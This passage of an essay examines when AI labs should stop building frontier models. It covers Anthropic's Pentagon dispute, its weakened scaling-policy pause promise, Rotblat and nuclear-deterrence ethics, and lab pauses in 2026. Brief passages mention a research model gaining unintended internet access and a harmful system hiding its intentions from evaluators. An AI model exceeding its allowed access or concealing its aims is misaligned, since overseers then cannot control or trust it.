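The scholars went further than Anthropic, whose objection to weapons that choose their own targets would disappear once the technology improved. Catholic teaching on just war requires somebody to judge whether an attack is proportionate and whether it spares civilians, and the scholars think only a human being can do this. Such a weapon therefore fails the test by definition. OSV News' *Catholic moral theologians, ethicists back Anthropic in government AI showdown* (2026) reports that they would oppose these weapons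 even if engineers showed them to be perfectly reliable. "War is a human activity," Charles Camosy, one of the brief's main writers, told Crux in *Prominent Catholic thinkers pen brief for embattled AI giant Anthropic* (2026).

*Conscientious Objection and Anthropic* (2026), a post on a legal blog, treats the refusal as an act of conscience by a company and compares it with Hobby Lobby, the Supreme Court's 2014 ruling on contraception insurance. Rubio was sceptical of Hobby Lobby's claim, because an employer is remote from an employee's decision to use contraception and the employee does not need the employer's help. Her support for Anthropic is consistent with this, because a company whose model selects targets is close to the killing, and the people killed have no say in it.

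On the government's side, Hegseth argued that a model with too many restrictions might stop working in the middle of an operation and get soldiers killed. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one against Anthropic, accepting that the Pentagon had acted reasonably. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also rejected the company's claim of retaliation. A month earlier, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco had reached the opposite conclusion about a parallel designation under another law and blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic.

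The case is unfinished. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argued on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

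Anthropic's refusal is fairly impressive as resistance. The company says that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, and it accepted that risk shortly before selling its shares to the public. The refusal was also narrow, since Anthropic had offered the Pentagon every other lawful use, and it could not stop the Pentagon from buying a less restricted model elsewhere. Its main value may be as an example to others, the opposite of scandal, but that depends on how the dispute ends. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic's lawyers warn the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If the ruling stands, other developers may learn from Anthropic that refusing is too expensive.

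### Asking governments to slow the labs down

People at the labs have also asked governments to slow the whole industry. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It urged the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed him.

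In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed a law requiring frontier labs to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. Government could block a dangerous training run, and labs would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping regulation to suit themselves, as Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. The charge is more plausible for some parts of the plan than for others. Assessments and resident evaluators cost about the same for a small lab as for a large one, so they would burden a newcomer more than Anthropic, which already does some of this. The waiting period, however, would hurt the leading company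 most, because its rivals could use the time to catch up. A power to block training runs could also stop Anthropic's own. Still, a company might welcome moderate rules to head off harsher ones, such as the ban on recursive self-improvement that demonstrators demanded outside its headquarters.

A good rule is still good if its sponsor is selfish, but motive matters in deciding whether these appeals count as resistance in Rubio's sense. The staff letter counts, though modestly. Signing alongside a thousand colleagues carries little risk, and the signatories asked for the means to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. But they told the public, from inside the companies, that people who build these systems want limits on them. That corrects the legislator who assumed that the builders cannot really be worried.

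Amodei's position is different because he directs the building of frontier AI. A driver may sincerely campaign for a lower speed limit, but he isn't resisting speeding while speeding himself. Amodei can answer that slowing down alone might make things worse, and the game between two labs showed that this can be true of a company that would gladly slow down if the others did. Such a company would make the appeals he makes, but so would one that expected Washington to do nothing and wanted credit for asking.

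Anthropic's conduct can help to tell these explanations apart. Its mixed record on California's safety bills fits either one. Lobbying for the parts of Amodei's plan that would hurt the company most, or accepting a stricter version than he proposed, would be stronger evidence. Anthropic could also apply the waiting period to its own models before any law requires it. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for eleven days in the autumn and remains in the race, so a company can survive a short delay, though 90 days would be much harder.

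## Setting the conditions for stopping

Aquinas allows a starving man to take bread, but the permission ends when his need does. Similarly, if a lab may build because careless rivals would otherwise lead, it loses that permission when the rivals give up, become careful, or turn out never to have been close. People inside a project find it hard to notice that the threat has gone, and harder to act on it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat did act, leaving the Manhattan Project after he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb program.

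### Rotblat and the German bomb

Rotblat left Warsaw in 1939 to work with James Chadwick in Liverpool. He already suspected that uranium could make a bomb and had tried to put the idea out of his mind. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he explains that the invasion of Poland changed this. He feared that German scientists would build the weapon, and he thought that only the threat of an equal reply would stop Hitler from using it. Early in 1944 he joined the British team at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb.

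That March, over dinner at the Chadwicks' house, Rotblat heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remark that its main purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Towards the end of the year Chadwick told him that the Germans had abandoned their bomb. Rotblat asked to go home. Security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviets, much of it invented. He left on Christmas Eve, after agreeing to tell his colleagues only that he was worried about his wife.

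Rotblat later described why others stayed. Many were curious to see whether their calculations were right, and thought the argument about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped, but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let somebody else decide what happened to the bomb.

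The argument about Japan was the most serious of these reasons, and it may have been a good one. But it wasn't why the scientists had joined, since nobody was racing Japan to a bomb. Someone whose original reason no longer holds should ask whether the new one would have been enough to make them start. AI labs have also changed their reasons. In 2015 Altman wanted to forestall Google, and in 2021 Anthropic's founders were worried about OpenAI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Each worry may be justified, but a lab that can always name another rival will always have a reason to keep building.

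The German threat had also faded long before Rotblat heard about it. By 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, but Allied investigators became confident of this only in November 1944, when they read captured papers in Strasbourg. Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years before resigning, draws on this history in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He argues that anyone who races must keep checking how close the rival is, so as not to "race your own shadow". He adds that a rival just behind may be unable to overtake if it has kept up by copying, in which case the leader could slow both by slowing itself.

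Rotblat's departure did not stop the bomb, and because he hid his reason it set no example at the time. The scientists who stayed achieved little more. Saunders recalls that the physicist Leo Szilárd organised a petition asking President Truman to tell Japan the surrender terms before using the weapon. It never reached Truman, and Groves responded by looking for evidence that Szilárd had broken the law. Rotblat went on to help found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them. He also came to doubt his original reasoning, because he thought that Hitler, in his last days in the bunker, would have destroyed London whatever the retaliation.

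### Accepting nuclear deterrence on conditions

After the war, governments justified their nuclear weapons much as Rotblat had first justified his work. Catholic leaders had to decide whether a country may keep nuclear weapons because an enemy has them, even if it must never use them. In a message to the United Nations in June 1982, Pope John Paul II wrote that in the conditions of the time, deterrence based on balance "may still be judged morally acceptable" as a step towards progressive disarmament, but never as an end in itself. He warned against being satisfied with that minimum, because the danger of an explosion remained.

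The American bishops worked out what this required in their 1983 letter *The Challenge of Peace*, which gave nuclear deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance". If the weapons exist only to stop others from using theirs, a government may not plan to fight and win a nuclear war. It needs only enough weapons to deter, so it may not seek superiority. It must judge every new weapon by whether it makes disarmament more or less likely.

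These conditions suit a safety-focused lab surprisingly well. The rule against superiority would let it stay close enough to the frontier to study dangerous systems and influence other companies, but not try to get ahead of them. Amodei's plan, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is to set an example that makes rivals compete on safety. He concedes that this still works to some extent from behind, although he thinks it works better for the leader. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses this concession to argue that Anthropic's lead also draws others into a race to superintelligence. The best reply is Karnofsky's hope that a careful leader could spend a few months using controlled AI systems for safety research, which requires a lead of a few months. A lab that gives this reason should be able to show that it would use its lead that way.

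The philosophers John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez rejected nuclear deterrence in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They argued that the Western threat included destroying cities, and that a government can't make such a threat credible unless many people are really willing to carry it out. A leader might privately be bluffing, but the officers under him and the citizens who support the policy cannot all be. Someone who intends to kill innocent people under certain conditions already has a murderous intention, even if those conditions never arise. They concluded that the West had to give up its deterrent at once, alone if necessary, even at the risk of Soviet domination. Keeping it during disarmament talks was no better, because the intention would continue.

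A lab does not threaten to kill anyone, so their argument would apply to it only if building frontier AI were wrong in itself. Anyone who thinks it is cannot justify the work by saying that the lab will stop as soon as its rivals do. For everyone else, the argument is a reminder to decide whether the work is permissible before setting conditions for stopping.

In November 2017 Pope Francis condemned the possession of nuclear weapons as well as their use, and repeated this at Hiroshima two years later. He was concerned about the effects of any nuclear explosion on people and the environment, and about the risk of an accidental one. One can read this as a change in the teaching or as a finding that the governments had broken the conditions. The second reading has a precedent from 1998, when more than seventy American bishops belonging to Pax Christi, a Catholic peace movement, concluded that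 their country was failing the test of 1983 because it meant to keep its weapons indefinitely.

The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 15,000 by 2017, as defenders of deterrence could point out, but the nuclear powers were also replacing their old weapons with new ones. The bishops of 1983 had set no date by which disarmament had to make progress, and they had no power over the governments. Their temporary permission for deterrence lasted 35 years. A lab's permission could last as long if its only condition is that the lab work towards something better.

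### Getting out of a wrong already under way

People who conclude that they should never have started something may do further harm by stopping at once. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady calls this the problem of extrication in *Escaping from the Bomb* (1989), an essay on immoral deterrence. For example, a new government that inherits an unjust war may be unable to withdraw its troops overnight without exposing villagers to a massacre. Coady thinks such leaders may continue the wrong for a time, but only as far as necessary to end it.

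This permission is much narrower than the one claimed for a lesser evil. The leaders have to admit that the war is wrong and be trying to end it, so they can't launch a new offensive just because it looks winnable. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez would still object, since they hold that nobody may intend a murder, even briefly. Coady's approach seems better suited to wrongs that people cannot end immediately.

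A lab that came to think it should never have entered the race could use this permission to keep its existing models running while hospitals and other customers found replacements. It would have to protect the weights from theft, and it could continue publishing safety research. It could hardly use the permission to justify training a stronger model unless it showed that the race could not end without one. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share filing to mean that its core plan is for AI systems to build more powerful ones, which would take the company further into the race. Anthropic doesn't claim to be extricating itself, because it doesn't think it was wrong to enter.

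### The promise Anthropic made and withdrew

Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy, which its rivals later copied, contained a condition for stopping. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The company sorted dangers into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The promise did not depend on what anyone else was doing.

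Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed it. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in the announcement. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not call them safe, but the results did not prove them dangerous. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time it finished. Governments had done less than the company hoped, and one company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. RAND, an American research institute, had judged that the strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable spies, was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security services.

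Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always pass. It deserves some credit for admitting it was changing the rule instead. But uncertain tests are a reason to be more careful, and the company treated them that way in 2025, when it adopted stricter safeguards without being sure it needed them.

The main argument was that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, repeats this argument and adds that the situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to tying the company "to the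 mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who could hear the Sirens without steering towards them because his sailors had tied him to the mast and he couldn't free himself when he wanted to.

The competitive argument is sound if its facts are right, as the two-lab table showed. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. Anyone who relied on the promise when they took a job there, or defended the company to a sceptical friend, now has to reconsider that decision.

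### Commitments that depend on rivals

Three narrower commitments in an appendix to the current policy replaced the promise. Most of them apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment until it can, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
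| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The commitment for a clear lead is close to Rotblat's reasoning, because Anthropic's excuse for hurrying ends when nobody is close behind. It also answers the question of how the company would use a lead. But unlike Rotblat's reasoning, it leaves Anthropic free to build unless there is *clear evidence* that the threat is absent. In the earlier illustration with two labs, building was the safer choice only if the rival was more than 83 per cent likely to go ahead regardless. Suppose clear evidence means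 being 95 per cent sure that no rival will have such a model soon. A lab that followed the appendix would then go on building when the chance of a rival having one was 50 per cent, or even 10, although pausing would be safer by its own figures.

The condition in the commitment about careful competitors is also hard to meet because every competitor near the frontier must have good enough safeguards, so one reckless company is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment. If there are four competitors, and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of having good enough safeguards, the chance that all of them do is only 24 per cent.

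That leaves the case in which several labs are close together and at least one is careless, which is how defenders of building usually describe the present. Anthropic has not committed to delay in that case. In the policy it says it would "strongly consider" pausing, and when it revised the text in April, Anthropic (2026) stressed that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, a freedom every company already has.

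These rules may soon matter. Anthropic announced in a filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated research (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself.

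The main test is whether AI is doubling the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings two years' worth of gains. If computing power and better methods previously made training nine times as effective each year, a doubled pace would make it 81 times as effective, because the gains multiply. Anthropic has to separate AI's effect from the effects of extra staff and chips. Zinner reports that METR read the unredacted version of the company's August risk report and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought Anthropic might have met the test by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

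Experts with inside access were therefore arguing over whether a figure was just above or just below two. Anthropic also told investors that it had in the past noticed such an acceleration only afterwards. Declaring the threshold met on the basis of a forecast was the cautious choice, but it did not trigger a pause. The company's plan at this point is to keep detailed records of its AI development, attempt ambitious security projects, test its models' aims more thoroughly and submit its risk reports to outside review.

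### What insiders say would make them stop

Karnofsky told Wiblin, speaking only for himself, that he would not choose a level of capability at which to stop. A very powerful system would not worry him if he had good reason to think it meant no harm. If a system could do unlimited damage and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would not want to be involved. In uncertain cases between these, he would ask what a pause could achieve. Announcing one might persuade governments and other companies to act, or people might laugh at it and keep racing.

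His clear case is a real condition for stopping, because researchers could observe the signs. But a capable system that meant harm might hide them, which would put it among the uncertain cases, where the decision depends on a guess about politics. Governments may also be less ready to believe a lab when it stops if it has spent years telling them that it can manage the danger.

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may someday have to leave the race unilaterally, and suggests that it could then turn to advocacy and publish its alignment research. He doesn't say how anyone would know when to leave, and he wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would do it. He is more definite about his own departure. He would count losing the freedom to write publicly as a strong reason to go, and he would leave if he decided that joining had been a mistake.

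In his November essay, Amodei gives his own condition for stopping. He thinks pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This reverses the burden of proof that Anthropic accepted in 2023, when it meant to act as though safety might be impossible until it had enough evidence to the contrary. The condition also depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe does not meet this condition, because the leaders could still expect to find one.

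Amodei and Carlsmith also disagree about how much the case for building depends on the threat from rivals. Carlsmith thinks the benefits of superintelligence cannot justify the present risk, so on his view building is excusable only while there are careless rivals. Amodei also relies on the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be safe, so if every authoritarian state gave up developing it, he would lose only one of his reasons for building. An employee who joined for Carlsmith's reason should not assume that the company will stop when that reason no longer applies.

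### The pauses of 2026

Labs stopped some of their work this year. Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn from rewards. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI describes a wider pause from 20 September to 1 October, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now runs frontier training without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires a review before staff can use a research model, and another before release.

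These pauses had observable causes and led to specific repairs. But OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume.

Anthropic followed on 30 November with a six-week delay to its next model. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend it in January if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security. This pause concerned release, unlike OpenAI's in September. Eadicicco (2026) describes its aim in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* as ensuring that safety measures keep up with development. Delaying a release protects the public from misuse in the meantime, but does much less to prevent a model from causing harm inside the company or speeding up development of the next one.

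*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's prices are weak evidence, and investors might have reacted differently to a year's delay. Still, the rise suggests that people sometimes overestimate how much the market will punish caution.

### Who should judge

Someone with $10 million in shares who votes for a pause that cuts the share price by a fifth would lose $2 million. Most people would find it hard not to be influenced by that, even if they never consciously thought about it. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount* (2026). That generous pledge weakens the charge of greed. But the founders would still be very rich on what they kept, and a founder who plans to pay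 for cures with the donated money has an unselfish reason to want a high share price.

Companies can also use shares to keep staff quiet. Saunders reports that when he left OpenAI, the company had departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares, sometimes worth millions of dollars, if they criticised it. OpenAI dropped the agreements after they became public. Anthropic now promises that no agreement of this kind will stop its staff from raising safety concerns.

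One advantage of equity is that a shareholder who calls for a halt is more believable because she stands to lose money by it, as Coxon was when he left before his shares vested. For the same reason, her assurance that all is well is less believable. Labs could therefore let any senior safety researcher stop a training run, but let only people with no shares decide whether to restart it.

Saunders thinks that, money aside, people who have spent years building a system, or making it safe, cannot be relied on to examine its dangers critically. He saw this at OpenAI while the company was drafting its safety framework. The first draft left open whether OpenAI would release a system in its most dangerous category, and a senior executive asked Saunders whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. After objections, the company committed to not releasing such a system, but its chief executive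 could still overrule the safety advisers.

To keep outside reviewers of its risk reports independent, Anthropic requires that they and everyone above them in their organisation have no financial interest in the company and no family or partner there. Their reviews are public, but the chief executive and the member of staff responsible for the policy make the decisions. If the case for going ahead depends largely on the risk that other companies pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the decision. That is a sensible safeguard for the replaceability argument, though the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

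### Writing a condition that can be met

| Condition | Written in advance? | Observable? | Judged by someone without a stake? | Reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotblat: Germany has no bomb | No, but clear to him | Yes, two years late | He decided for himself, at some cost | Yes |
| US bishops: deterrence no longer leads to disarmament | Yes, with no date | Partly | Yes, but with no power | Yes, after decades |
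| Anthropic in 2023: safeguards fall short | Yes | Only partly | No | Yes, until the company withdrew it |
| Anthropic in 2026: a clear lead | Yes | Partly | Partly | Unlikely in a close race |
| Amodei: safe AI is impossible | Yes, in a sentence | No | No | Unclear |
| OpenAI's September pause | No | Yes | No | It happened |

Writing a condition down in advance helps only if its author cannot easily rewrite it. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in under three years. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter safeguards, it also dropped the requirement that they stop the most sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that such thefts mattered little at that level of danger. That may be true, but a company should not change a requirement just as it comes into force. A rule that any weakening takes effect only after a year, or only with the trust's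 consent, would let the company correct mistakes without escaping its promises.

A stopping condition is reachable if it could come true in the world the lab expects and the lab could then afford to stop. Affording it may be the harder part. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion, roughly six times the cash it had in October. The company also earns money, but every contract signed on the assumption of rapid growth makes a long halt more expensive. A lab that is serious about stopping would negotiate in advance the right to postpone such purchases.

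It also needs to know what stopping would involve. Saunders thinks it unrealistic to send everyone home, and suggests moving staff from making models more capable to making existing ones more reliable. He suggests doing this if the lead has grown large enough, or if either side has changed so that it matters less who wins.

A usable promise might therefore commit the lab to stop training anything stronger than its best model if a panel of named outsiders finds, at two quarterly meetings in a row, that no careless rival is within six months of the lab. The panel would look at rivals' released models and known chip supplies. The lab would have to show that the threat was still real, and would stop if the evidence was unclear. It would start again only when the panel agreed.

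The panel's rule would sometimes make a careful lab wait while a hidden rival caught up. The rule Anthropic has chosen could instead lead a lab to race a rival that doesn't exist. The people exposed to the danger would have good reason to prefer the panel's rule if the lab's own systems were the larger risk, and Anthropic's if a rival's systems were.

An employee can set her own conditions for quitting without anyone's permission. She might decide to resign if her company releases a model over the written objections of its own testers, or if it lobbies against a binding limit that its main rivals have accepted. She should give a list of these conditions to a friend outside the industry who will ask her about it every few months. She should also save enough to live on for a year, so that she can afford to resign.
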